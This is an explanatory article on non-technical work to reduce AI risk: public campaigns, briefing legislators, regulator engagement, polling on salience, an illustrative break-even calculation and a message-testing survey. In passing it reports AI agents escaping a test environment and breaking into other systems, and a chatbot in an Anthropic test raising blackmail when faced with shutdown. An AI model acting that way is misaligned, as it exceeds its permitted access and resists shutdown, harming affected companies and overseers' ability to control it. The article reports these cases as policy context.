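# Communication, regulator engagement and other non-technical work to reduce AI risk

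## What non-technical work on AI risk is, and who does it

Non-technical work on AI risk is communication, policy engagement and the spreading of current knowledge, meant to make a catastrophe from advanced AI less likely. It differs from technical safety research, in which people study and modify AI systems. People who do non-technical work might make a video for a science channel, brief a senator's staff, comment on a draft regulation or write a newsletter for officials about what the newest models can do. Much of the work concerns a handful of frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

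### What people fear

The feared outcomes fall roughly into misuse and loss of control. Misuse means people using AI for attacks they could not otherwise manage. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes criminals and state-linked groups already using AI in cyberattacks. It also describes several developers adding safeguards to new models in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would give novices real help in building biological weapons. Loss of control means AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. The most extreme concern is existential risk from AI, the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent, severe loss of human control over the future. That worry usually centres on superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Experts disagree about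 how likely these outcomes are. Bengio and colleagues, whose evidence stops at December 2025, judged that the systems of the time could not cause a loss of control. In April 2026 most AI experts in academia and industry saw no scientific support for claims of imminent danger to humanity, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*. Since then OpenAI's agents have broken out of an internal test environment and hacked the code-sharing platform Hugging Face. Hajdari describes this episode in *'A gamble with our lives'*, along with break-ins by Anthropic's Claude models. These incidents fall well short of a permanent loss of control, but they make the earlier assessments look dated.

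Technical research might in principle deal with all this by producing models that reliably do what their makers intend. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest organisations in the field, concluded in its January 2024 strategy update that researchers were very unlikely to manage this in time, and that governments would first have to halt progress toward smarter-than-human AI. Even if researchers did manage it, a safety technique that works in one laboratory would not reduce the risk from a rival that doesn't use it. Bengio and colleagues point out that competition pushes developers to favour speed over risk management, that developers have reasons to keep what they know private, and that nobody can recall a model once its weights (the numbers that make it up) are public.

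### The kinds of work

Public communication addresses people with no official role in AI policy. ControlAI, a British campaign group, sponsored an episode of Hank Green's YouTube science show, SciShow, that drew 1.8 million views. All the videos on ControlAI's own channel in 2025 and 2026 had together drawn about 8,000, The Philadelphia Inquirer reports. The usual theory of change is that viewers form an opinion and write to their legislators, which influences how the legislators vote. This is most likely to fail because of low salience, which means that people may hold an opinion on an issue but rank it below other problems. Surveys find that most Americans favour government rules for AI, but when the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing veterans, looked into the public's concerns about AI, existential risk came last, behind job losses and the effect on human relationships. View counts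 don't measure changes in either opinion or salience.

Briefing legislators means explaining a risk or a bill to them and their staff, often in private. In 2023 MIRI's chief executive, Malo Bourgon, took part in one of the US Senate's AI Insight Forums. Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, opened it by asking those present for their "p(doom)", their probability that AI could lead to a doomsday scenario, while senators and staff took notes.

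Work with regulators helps settle the details that a statute leaves open. A regulator is an official or agency that writes detailed rules under a law, applies them or enforces them. Outsiders can suggest wording, tests and thresholds. For example, the European Union's AI Act sets out duties for developers of general-purpose models in broad terms. Independent experts spent most of a year drafting a code of practice on how to meet those duties, while companies, academics and campaign groups commented on the drafts.

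Keeping decision-makers up to date is the least visible of these activities, because the person doing it need not be asking for anything. On 29 November 2026 the AI Security Institute, the British government's testing body, wrote to Prime Minister Andy Burnham that AI companies were now using AI to build their next models, with evidence that this was speeding up development. Burnham read the passage to a committee of MPs the next day, according to the transcript in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026). The International AI Safety Report also keeps decision-makers informed, but more slowly. More than 100 experts contributed to it, over 30 countries and international organisations nominated advisers, and it contains no policy recommendations. When it came out in February 2026, its evidence was already two months old.

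### Legislators, ministers, regulators and standards bodies

These officials have different powers, so a pitch that suits one may be useless to another. Legislators vote on statutes. They cover every subject from farm subsidies to defence, most of them answer to voters, and they need a majority, so it helps if an advocate brings a short explanation, a reason why constituents care and preferably a fellow legislator from the other party. MIRI, which wants a worldwide shutdown of frontier AI development, says in its communications strategy that policymakers "deal mostly in compromise". An all-or-nothing demand is therefore awkward to put to legislators.

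Ministers run government departments, as cabinet secretaries do in the United States, though cabinet secretaries do not sit in Congress. A minister can often use existing powers to fund a testing institute or open negotiations abroad, and can put a bill into the government's programme. People can help a minister by explaining clearly what the department could do this year and who will object.

Regulators can act only within their statutes, so they can use proposed wording for an incident-report form but not a warning that AI might end humanity. Much of this practical work remains to be done. In *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026*, Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026) assessed 24 countries on public information up to the end of August and found that fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. In a footnote to MIRI's 2024 update, one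 dissenting researcher wanted the institute to put its effort into this kind of work. The researcher thought that empirically grounded arguments for regulators and government scientists, and sound metrics for safety standards, were scarcer than philosophical arguments for the public.

Committees of experts, many of them company employees, agree by consensus on the technical specifications that standards bodies such as the British Standards Institution publish. Compliance is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it. The most influential participants are usually those who bring usable technical text and keep attending meetings.

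### Who does the work, and who pays

Campaign groups such as ControlAI and the Future of Life Institute (FLI) ask the public and politicians for something specific. Think tanks write policy analysis and comment on other people's work. For example, the Centre for the Governance of AI and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience both reviewed the International AI Safety Report. Research institutes do both technical and non-technical work. MIRI still does technical research but prioritises policy and communications. US charity law limits what it can do to enact policy, so it works with organisations that are freer to advocate. Jeffrey Ladish, a former Anthropic security engineer, founded the nonprofit Palisade Research to show policymakers how AI can evade human control, and later concluded that there were plenty of findings but few people to explain them.

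Safety staff inside the companies supply much of the information for this work, because they test the models first. Researchers who build the models sometimes speak up too, as Jacob Coxon did on resigning from Anthropic in September 2026. Individual writers and video makers also take part, some of whom previously worked on other subjects. The Frame Fellowship, which closed with an event in Berkeley in the spring of 2026, supported a dozen or so experienced creators for eight weeks, including former climate activists and someone who had recently switched from making videos about novels. It required 60% of what they made in that time to deal with AI's effects on society. Creators who accept money to cover AI risk do not always share the fear. Green, whose channel carried the ControlAI episode, told the newspaper of leaning toward the view that "it's silly to think AI would kill us".

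The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that wealthy technology donors have spent hundreds of millions of dollars over the past decade to get elite institutions to take existential risk from AI seriously. Two of the most influential, the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and the early Skype employee Jaan Tallinn, were also early investors in Anthropic. So some of the people who fund warnings about AI have had a stake in a company that, according to its rivals, regulation would favour. Super PACs backed by Meta, OpenAI and technology figures allied with President Trump make this charge, though their backers have a commercial interest of their own. (A super PAC is a US political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to or coordinate with candidates.)

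The investments are documented, but they do not establish a motive. The charge also fits parts of the movement badly, because the worldwide shutdown that MIRI wants would close Anthropic's frontier work along with everyone else's. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee and critic of the company's safety practices, rejects the idea that advocates raise the alarm to help the laboratories. He worries instead that many advocates are too cosy with AI companies and too reluctant to propose anything that would really hurt those companies.

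Smaller sums also create incentives. FLI has funded 30 projects to make AI safety content and says it plans to spend $100,000 a month on them. Creators also depend on their audiences. Drew Spartz, who runs a YouTube channel on AI safety, made a video about a test at Anthropic in which a chatbot, faced with being shut down, raised the possibility of blackmail. The video flopped until Spartz changed "blackmail" in the title to "murder", based on a detail deep in Anthropic's paper. It then reached 10 million views. Other work depends on government support. The UK AI Security Institute provides part of the secretariat for the International AI Safety Report. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are among the report's industry reviewers, though the independent writing team had full discretion over the content.

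### From caution to campaigning

For years most people in the field avoided communicating with the general public. MIRI aimed its outreach mainly at technical audiences who might do relevant research. The field drew many of its early supporters from the effective altruism movement. *Alignment is hard. Communicating that is harder*, a post on the movement's forum, describes the movement's consensus as a belief that bluntness with the public "would cause social havoc". Others feared that they would be ridiculed, that the issue would become a party-political fight, or that talk of immensely powerful machines would tempt more people to build them. These are all forms of backfire, meaning effects of the work that raise the risk it was meant to lower or make that risk harder to lower.

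Campaigning can also damage community epistemics, meaning how well a group's habits help its members form true beliefs and correct false ones. A commenter under *AI scares and changing public beliefs*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, recalls watching this happen in climate science. A blogger kept finding statistical errors in reconstructions of past temperatures, and some researchers grew defensive, convinced that sceptics would exploit any admission of error. The commenter thought they were right about the sceptics, which makes the problem hard. This is one person's recollection and doesn't show how common such defensiveness was.

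The reticence gave way in 2023. ChatGPT had been released the previous November, and on 22 March the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. If the laboratories would not, it said, governments should impose a moratorium. The letter also asked for dedicated regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power and liability for harm. It has 31,810 signatures, but no major laboratory announced a pause in response. A year later, Aguirre (2024), in *The Pause Letter*, credited it with sparking a global debate. It may well have done so, but ChatGPT was sparking debate too, and nobody knows what would have happened without the letter.

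In May, the Center for AI Safety published its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, which holds that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The organisers wanted to make the worry easier to voice and to let experts see how many others shared it. They checked signatories by email or personal contact, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the field's most eminent researchers, signed, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Unlike the pause letter, the statement did not oblige anyone to act, which probably helped it attract signatories.

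In an article in *TIME*, MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky called for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs. The article was the magazine's most visited page for a week, and many non-specialists reacted more sensibly than MIRI's leaders had expected. MIRI still thought policy efforts were "very unlikely to save us", but it considered the alternatives even less likely to succeed, so it shifted towards policy work.

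Campaigning grew much larger in 2025 and 2026. In autumn 2025, an FLI statement called for a prohibition on superintelligence until it has strong public support and there is broad scientific consensus that it can be safe; 134,015 people have signed. The supporters of a March 2026 declaration included Steve Bannon, Bernie Sanders, labour unions and a conservative think tank, though not all of them share the fear of extinction. That September, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a bill to outlaw developing superintelligence in the United States, with prison terms of up to 20 years.

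### The law in December 2026

The United States has no federal statute on frontier AI. In September, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) described a Congress without consensus and a president opposed to regulation. By 4 December, three serious bills had been proposed, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models, and each would leave stronger state laws in force, but only one has a Republican backer. Meanwhile, the administration in effect already requires approval before an advanced model is released, and a White House body, the SI Force, has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. In the European Union, the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. An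 amendment postponed stricter rules for high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Britain has no dedicated AI act, and in October *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) found ministers struggling to agree on how far rules should go and which risks they should address. Prime Minister Burnham wants other nations to adopt the principle that humans must always retain control over AI systems, which is set out in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026). He intends to pursue international agreement through Britain's G20 presidency in 2027, but Trump told the United Nations in September that he would resist any such limits, as Hits Radio's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments* reported.

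## Deciding whether the work is worth doing

Ideally, people deciding whether to do this work would know its counterfactual effect, the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. Nobody has measured this for AI risk, and it may be impossible to measure, since there is no evidence of who prevented a catastrophe that never happens. A more practical approach is to check the evidence for each step in the theory of change, the series of steps by which the work should reduce AI risk.

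### From a message to a lower risk

For a public campaign to reduce AI risk, its message has to reach people and make them more concerned about AI. They then have to rank AI above other problems and put pressure on legislators or companies. That pressure has to change a law or a company's conduct, and the change has to make a catastrophe less likely.

Reach is the easiest link to show. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien, 2026) looks back on the first year of the book of the same name, in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI argue that superhuman AI would kill everyone. The book became a bestseller immediately, and Representative Brad Sherman held it up in Congress in January 2026. However, sales figures don't show what readers did next.

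Concern about AI is widespread too. In October, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Bull, 2026) reported that 64% of Americans held that view in a poll by the Associated Press and NORC. In a September poll by Quinnipiac University, 91% of adults considered AI guardrails important and 86% supported independent safety standards even if these slowed development (*Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms*, EconoTimes, 2026). The polls don't show that campaigners caused this concern, and by autumn people had plenty of other reasons for it, including the summer's break-ins by AI agents.

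Some polls deserve less trust than these. Lakshya Jain, who directs political data at the online magazine The Argument, complains in *Four things I changed my mind on after a year of polling* (2026) that interest groups often word their questions in biased ways and withhold unwelcome results. The AI Policy Institute's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026) comes from an advocacy group, so its results deserve some caution. In its June survey of 1,007 likely voters, 78% preferred mandatory standards to no regulation, 63% preferred an outright ban to no regulation, and 66% preferred mandatory standards to a ban. Each question made people choose between two approaches, so the answers show which one they preferred, but not how much they cared.

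The evidence that worrying about AI leads voters to prioritise it is poor. The Argument polled 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026. Jain reports in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* that 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction and 6% put AI among their top two issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but left AI out of their top two, so about 2% thought extinction likely and ranked AI in their top two. That is roughly one in fourteen of those who expected extinction, compared with about one in seventeen of all voters. The figures are rounded, so the real gap could be somewhat wider or could disappear. Either way, voters who thought extinction likely were hardly more likely than others to treat AI as a leading political issue. Most of the voters who did rank AI highly had not called extinction likely, so presumably something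 else about AI bothered them.

AI may have become more important to voters since then, because the poll came before the July break-ins. In mid-October, EconoTimes reports, 35% of adults counted AI among the most important issues for their vote, against 85% for the economy and 64% for the war with Iran. People could name several issues, so the 35% isn't comparable with the earlier 6%. AI was still well down the list in the midterm elections. According to PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026), about four in ten voters named the economy as the country's most important issue, and about three in ten named the state of democracy. Saad (2026), in *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*, reported that the economy, healthcare and the Iran war ranked highest. Data centres may make AI more important to voters indirectly. In Gallup's October survey, 30% of registered voters rated data centre construction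 extremely important to their vote. Voters who are angry about data centres do put pressure on legislators, but that pressure has little to do with extinction.

The evidence on pressure itself comes mostly from campaigners' own accounts. In *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, ControlAI's Leticia García Martínez reports that British MPs became easier to engage as more constituents emailed them and more of their colleagues got involved. García Martínez also gives some of the credit to deepfake scandals and the visible pace of AI, so it is hard to separate the campaign's effect from that of the events around it.

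There is even less evidence that pressure changes laws or companies. No major AI lab announced a pause after the 2023 open letter, and Congress has passed no law on frontier AI. The Trump administration now in effect requires approval for advanced models, but only since Anthropic found in early 2026 that its Mythos model could hack at the level of a nation state. Advocates may have helped, but the model's abilities would have alarmed officials anyway.

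There is almost no evidence on whether such rules lower the risk, which makes this the least tested link. A law can be badly drafted, go unenforced or fail to cover a developer in another country, and the European Union's duties for general-purpose models are less than a year and a half old. Of the links that have been tested, the one from concern to salience looks weakest.

People who brief officials directly can skip the public altogether. They then rely on officials to act when few voters are asking them to.

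### The case for doing it

Supporters first argue that many officials know little about AI. Mass_Driver, a pseudonymous author at the Center for AI Policy, a small Washington advocacy group, made this argument in a 2025 series of posts, *An Activist View of AI Governance*. The first post partly appealed for donations to the group, so the author had a stake in the conclusion. In December 2024 Mass_Driver met at least five congressional offices, including some on the Judiciary Committee, that were very surprised to learn that existing whistleblower laws did not cover AI developers. The following April, the director of a district office asked for material to help explain what a data centre is. García Martínez, who quotes these episodes, found British parliamentarians equally surprised to learn that no engineer programs AI systems to deceive their users or resist shutdown.

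Low salience is an argument for the work. When few voters follow an issue, a legislator loses little by leaving it to whoever lobbies on it, so a handful of well-prepared advocates may make a difference even though they can't match the companies' money. By Mass_Driver's count, Amazon employed 126 federal lobbyists in 2024, Alphabet 90, Meta 65 and OpenAI 18, for a total of 299. That total overstates the lobbying on AI, since Amazon's lobbyists surely spend much of their time on other things, but it also leaves out support staff, work in the states, lawsuits and public relations. Technology investors and companies were also putting up to $200 million into two super PACs for the 2026 elections.

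Mass_Driver went through the websites and LinkedIn pages of organisations working on AI governance in the United States and counted the equivalent of 202.5 full-time researchers and 55.75 full-time advocates, or 3.6 researchers per advocate. The series usually rounds this down to three. The count relied largely on job titles and on Mass_Driver's judgement about how managers and support staff divided their time. It left out the Center for AI Policy, whose ten staff would have lowered the ratio to about 3.1 if all of them counted as advocates. Mass_Driver shares the underlying list only on request, so few readers can check the count.

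The series calls this ratio backwards. It treats the value of governance work as roughly the quality of the ideas multiplied by the power of the advocacy behind them, so better ideas add almost nothing when that power is close to zero. Researchers help mainly by making advocates more effective, so each extra researcher adds more when there are more advocates to help. Many researchers also do some advocacy, but Mass_Driver calculates that if all of them spent a tenth of their time on it, at half the effectiveness of a professional, the ratio would still be close to three to one.

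This is a good argument for having more advocates than the field had in 2025, but it can't establish the right number. It may take a large team to write one sound draft of a bill, which every advocate in Washington can then use. Stronger advocacy also multiplies the damage when the idea is harmful. García Martínez agrees that advocacy needs more people and money but puts little weight on the ratio. The count predates the larger campaigns of late 2025 and 2026.

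MIRI had made the switch before anyone did this count, and had already changed course several times. It set out in 2000 to bring about smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, assuming that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Around 2003 it turned to making such AI safe. In December 2020 it said that a research push begun in 2017 had "largely failed". It spent the next two years looking for better plans, and the public reaction of 2023 then tipped it towards policy and communication. A member of MIRI's communications team wrote in a forum thread started by Roko that the institute still did some alignment research (work on making AI systems reliably pursue what their makers intend), "though much less than before". MIRI's *Announcing* (2026), a June newsletter, lists six new papers from its technical governance team.

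MIRI's leaders thought they were giving up little, because they had already lost faith in their main line of research. That reasoning doesn't apply to a team whose research is going well. Lisa Thiergart, the researcher who dissented in MIRI's 2024 update, thought research was the institute's greater strength in the longer run. She also expected more from influencing decision-makers at the laboratories than from substantial regulation in the next one to three years. Almost three years later, her doubt about regulation looks right for Congress but less so for Europe.

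### The case against, and the replies

People who take up non-technical work mostly give up research to do it. A commenter under MIRI's strategy update guessed that only ten to twenty people had ever tried an original line of attack on alignment, many of them with similar assumptions. On that view, the lack of progress is only weak evidence that the problem is hopeless. Physicists spent decades looking for the ether before Einstein did without it and progress came suddenly. If so few people are trying, losing even one or two of them to policy work would be a serious loss to research.

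*Why does LW not put much more focus on AI governance*, a 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, replies that outreach could give this research more time, and that solving alignment would still leave political problems, such as a permanent totalitarian regime. Mass_Driver replies that the basic research on why unregulated AI is dangerous, and on some harmless ways to regulate it, is finished, but this claim is about governance research. The three-to-one count excluded technical alignment researchers, so it gives them no reason to switch. Even on governance, a commenter under *Protesting Now for AI Regulation might be more Impactful than AI Governance* doubted that the policies were mostly worked out and saw technical solutions for governance as a big part of what is missing.

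A second complaint is that hardly anyone can show results. When MIRI raised funds in 2025, a commenter on the appeal asked which past projects had been "home runs" and how the institute could tell. In November 2026 MIRI launched an advertising campaign, with ads planned for cinemas and for outdoor sites in New York. In *rcc's Shortform*, rcc (2026) objected that the campaign's film neither defines superintelligence nor explains why it would threaten anyone. Another user thought this didn't matter much, since plenty of people already know the idea and distrust AI companies. Neither had data on viewers, and only a test of the message could settle the disagreement.

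Nobody knows how much a given piece of advocacy has lowered the risk of extinction, and the same is true of a given alignment paper. But other researchers can check whether a paper's technique works on today's models. An advocate's intermediate results, such as meetings held or signatures gathered, are easier to count, though it is harder to tell from them whether the work is succeeding.

Some decision-makers already know about the risks. Mass_Driver's stories of ignorance date from 2024 and early 2025, and since then Britain's prime minister and several members of Congress have taken up the subject. President Trump opposes international limits on AI, and explaining the risks to him again seems unlikely to change his mind. Supporters reply that a few informed leaders don't make up a whole legislature. García Martínez describes parliamentary offices where two to five staff have to cover every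 subject and most have no time to look for papers on AI. The reply seems right for ordinary members and their staff. For leaders who have heard the argument and rejected it, an advocate needs pressure, a better proposal or a different messenger.

The last objection is that public support is wide but shallow, as The Argument's poll suggests. Jain thinks the danger stays theoretical for voters until they see it in their own lives. But shallow opinion can harden quickly, and Jain compares AI with abortion. Polls showed for years that ending *Roe v. Wade*, the Supreme Court ruling that protected abortion rights, was unpopular, but they gave little sign of how badly Republicans would suffer until the Court overturned it in 2022. In the same discussion, Kobe Yank-Jacobs worried that only a crisis would make AI a more prominent issue. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 74% expected AI to become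 a more important political issue, but that doesn't show how much they cared about it themselves.

If it takes a crisis to move people, the crisis will move many of them without campaigners' help, and years of public persuasion could add little. Advocates would then do more good by having a bill ready and good relationships with the officials who will need it. MIRI similarly argues for laying policy groundwork before a disaster short of human extinction. Events in 2026 partly tested this idea. AI agents broke into other companies' systems in the summer, serious bills followed in the autumn, and most voters still ranked other issues first.

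### A break-even calculation

All the numbers in this calculation are invented. They show how the arguments fit together and are not estimates of anything.

A campaign lowers the expected risk of an existential catastrophe only if its chance of success multiplied by the size of the benefit exceeds its chance of backfiring multiplied by the size of the harm. Suppose a campaign has a 6% chance of succeeding, which would cut the risk by 0.1 percentage points, say from 10% to 9.9%, and a 3% chance of backfiring, which would raise the risk by 0.2 points. The expected benefit is 0.06 × 0.1 = 0.006 points and the expected harm is 0.03 × 0.2 = 0.006 points, so the campaign doesn't change the expected risk, even though it is twice as likely to succeed as to backfire.

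Small changes to any of the four numbers flip the sign:

| Assumption changed | Expected benefit (points) | Expected harm (points) | Net effect on risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.006 | 0.006 | None |
| Chance of success is 8% | 0.008 | 0.006 | Falls by 0.002 |
| Chance of success is 4% | 0.004 | 0.006 | Rises by 0.002 |
| A backfire adds only 0.1 points | 0.006 | 0.003 | Falls by 0.003 |
| Chance of backfire is 5% | 0.006 | 0.010 | Rises by 0.004 |

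If the catastrophe is extinction, even 0.002 percentage points comes to about 160,000 lives in expectation for a population of eight billion. This is why some people think even a small chance of success is worth pursuing, but it also makes a small chance of backfiring just as serious.

The 6% chance of success requires each of the six links in the chain to hold about 63% of the time, given that the earlier ones have held. If concern turns into salience only 10% of the time and the other links stay at 63%, the chance of success drops to about 1%, and the campaign raises expected risk by 0.005 points. The harm doesn't shrink along with the benefit, because a message can put off a potential ally or excite a rival developer as soon as it reaches them.

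Making the campaign bigger doesn't help if it doubles both chances, because the expected net benefit stays at zero. But if the campaigners are careful enough to notice half of the backfires in time to prevent the harm, the expected harm falls to 0.003 points and the expected net benefit becomes positive.

Opportunity cost raises the required chance of success further. Suppose the people running the campaign could instead have done research with a 10% chance of cutting risk by 0.02 points, an expected reduction of 0.002 points. The campaign's break-even chance of success is then 8%. It remains 6% for people with no comparable alternative.

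### For whom the choice differs

Technical researchers usually have the most to lose by switching to non-technical work. Someone with an original approach to alignment and good reason to think it is working should probably stay with it. The case for leaving is stronger for a researcher whose project several others could do equally well, and stronger still if AI systems come to do much of that research. Lack of political training need not rule out a switch, since García Martínez has watched colleagues from technical backgrounds do excellent work with lawmakers. But there are few routes in. A commenter under *Why does LW not put much more focus on AI governance* could name only four programmes that offered good advanced training, one of which took about ten people at a time. A researcher can also keep their technical job and brief officials now and then, which takes little research time, though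 Mass_Driver warns that part-timers get less practice and achieve less per hour.

A policy graduate who goes into advocacy gives up no alignment research. The likely alternative is a job writing governance papers, and Mass_Driver's argument applies most directly to that choice. If a dozen think tanks have already written about licensing AI developers, another paper will probably do less good than getting an existing one in front of the committee that is drafting a bill. Advocates can also work on things other than legislation. In the comments on *Shift Resources to Advocacy Now*, Mass_Driver lists targets including court cases, boycotts, corporate charters and voluntary standards at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Apart from boycotts, these depend much less on which issues the public considers most important.

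Funders can shift the ratio of researchers to advocates, which one person changing jobs hardly affects. They can also support several approaches at once instead of relying on one theory of change. Before awarding a grant, they could reasonably require the applicant to say what would count as success or failure and how anyone would know, as MIRI was asked in 2025. Funders can also pay for that measurement, which small campaign groups can rarely afford. With the industry's super PACs spending up to $200 million, another few hundred thousand dollars of election advertising would probably have no noticeable effect, while the same sum could pay several people to brief offices for a year.

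Employees of frontier developers have the most direct route to changing their company's conduct, because they can press for a change without first persuading the public or a legislature. They also often know about a problem months before outsiders do. Thiergart's hope of influencing laboratory decision-makers is most realistic for them. But they run the greatest personal risk, and they should find out what legal protection they have before they disclose anything. Resigning publicly can draw a lot of attention, as Jacob Coxon's departure from Anthropic did, but an employee can do it only once and loses access to the next model's test results.

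## Choosing a message and testing it

Campaigners who want the public to care about AI have to decide what to talk about first. They can say outright that AI might cause human extinction, or they can start with harms that people already recognise, such as job losses or children growing attached to chatbots, and build support for regulation from there. The choice matters most when there is little time to explain, as in an advertisement or on a doorstep. Private briefings allow more time, and some politicians have gone on to sign a statement that mentions extinction after one.

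### The case for nearer harms

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) argues that extinction is a poor subject for building a mass movement. Trippenbach and Scala work for the Seismic Foundation, the marketing veterans' group. The paper gives three psychological reasons. First, people tend to defend themselves against reminders of death by dismissing the message or clinging harder to what they already believe, which psychologists call terror management. Second, people underestimate exponential growth, so a scenario in which AI rapidly improves itself sounds far-fetched. Third, people engage more with information they can relate to their own lives, and nobody has lived through an AI takeover.

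Parents can easily imagine a chatbot harming their child. In a June 2025 survey of about 2,000 people in each of five countries, 69% of parents worried about their children forming a romantic relationship with an AI. Google searches for "AI regulation" had stayed near zero through the May 2023 statement on extinction risk from AI and the UK's AI safety summit that November. They rose in August 2025, when the press covered the suicide of 16-year-old Adam Raine and the lawsuit that followed. Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that search data fluctuate with the news.

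They also acknowledge that they borrowed the psychology from other fields and had no experiments showing that it applies to AI. Some of it fits the evidence badly. People looked up stories about suicide, even though those are also reminders of death. Reviews of climate research report inconsistent results on whether making the threat feel closer gets people to act. They themselves credit *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war, with mobilising the public, but they argue that its viewers knew about the bombing of Hiroshima and that many remembered the bombed cities of the Second World War. That seems right, but it also suggests that extinction should become easier to talk about as people see AI do alarming things. The paper came out eight months before the break-ins of July 2026.

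Starting with nearer harms reduces the risk of catastrophe only if the resulting laws also cover catastrophes. Outrage over chatbots and suicide could lead to safety testing before release, independent audits, liability for harm and protection for whistleblowers, all of which would be useful against more dangerous models, but it could also lead only to an age limit on chatbots. Trippenbach and colleagues say that getting the broader rules depends on campaigners deliberately linking each harm to them.

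### The case for talking about extinction

Some campaigners fear extinction far more than unemployment. If they talk only about jobs, they leave out their real reason for speaking, and listeners who find out may feel tricked. Opponents have an incentive to tell them. Campaigners can still mention jobs honestly, since plenty of people sincerely worry about both, but a speaker who starts with jobs should bring up extinction before someone else does.

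Talking about extinction also makes it clearer what the campaign is asking for. Someone who fears losing their job might be satisfied with retraining or a tax on automation, but neither would stop a company from building superintelligence. If legislators offered those measures, the campaign could lose much of its support.

Many people accept the message, at least when a pollster asks them about it. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* reports that 59% of the public agreed with the Center for AI Safety's extinction statement and 26% disagreed. The most common objection, mentioned by 36% of those who disagreed, was that other problems mattered more, particularly climate change. This is another case of low salience, and talking about jobs instead might help. But the objection suggests that many who rejected the statement did not find the idea of extinction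 absurd.

Critics worry that talk of extinction draws attention away from the harm AI does now. *Big bang, low bar* quotes an editorial in the journal *Nature* that urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" for this reason. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the idea in three online experiments between February and June 2024, with 10,800 participants, most of them American and the rest British. Participants read five news items about either AI as a catastrophic risk, its present harms such as bias and misinformation, or its benefits, while a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines and opening lines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that the items differed in content more than in tone.

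Reading the items about catastrophe made people rate AI as more capable of causing one, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. It did not consistently reduce concern about present harms. In the second experiment, people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which just missed statistical significance after correcting for the number of tests (P = 0.051). The third and largest experiment found no such drop. Participants thought present harms were more likely than existential ones, whichever items they read.

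This is good evidence that reading about extinction doesn't distract people from bias or deepfakes, at least for the next few minutes. It can't settle the whole dispute, because critics also worry about editors, funders and legislators, who have limited time for AI and may well spend less of it on bias if they spend more on extinction.

### The Seismic test

Trippenbach and colleagues tested their own advice on 20 and 21 October 2025 with an online survey of 1,063 people in the United States. They weighted the answers by gender, age, region, education and vote in the 2024 presidential election. The survey used 18 messages of similar length, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. In each of 15 questions, respondents saw four random messages and chose which would do most and which would do least to get them to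 act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. Each message appeared about 3,500 times, or three to four times per respondent on average.

In maximum difference scaling, or MaxDiff, people see a set of messages and pick the best and the worst. The simplest score for a message is the number of times people picked it as best minus the number of times they picked it as worst, with the difference divided by the number of times the message appeared. If ten people each see the same four messages once, for example, the difference for each message is divided by ten.

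| Message | Picked as best | Picked as worst | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs | 5 | 1 | (5 − 1) / 10 = 0.4 |
| Children | 3 | 1 | (3 − 1) / 10 = 0.2 |
| Weapons | 1 | 3 | (1 − 3) / 10 = −0.2 |
| Extinction | 1 | 5 | (1 − 5) / 10 = −0.4 |

Many respondents give everything a high mark on rating scales, and forcing them to choose between messages avoids this problem. With many more people and messages, the method produces a clear ranking.

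In Seismic's test, jobs came first and children second. The three messages about children all did about equally well, so this theme seems the safer choice for a campaigner who can't test the exact wording. Weapons of mass destruction did modestly well, while respondents were more likely to pick inequality, mental health and existential risk as worst. One message about an AI therapist lowered the average for mental health, which would otherwise have been zero. Existential risk had the lowest average.

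According to the paper's summary, existential risk came last in every demographic group, but the detailed results show it last or second to last in most groups and fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24. People aged 25 to 34 responded most strongly to inequality, and the messages about weapons appealed mainly to Trump voters and the oldest respondents.

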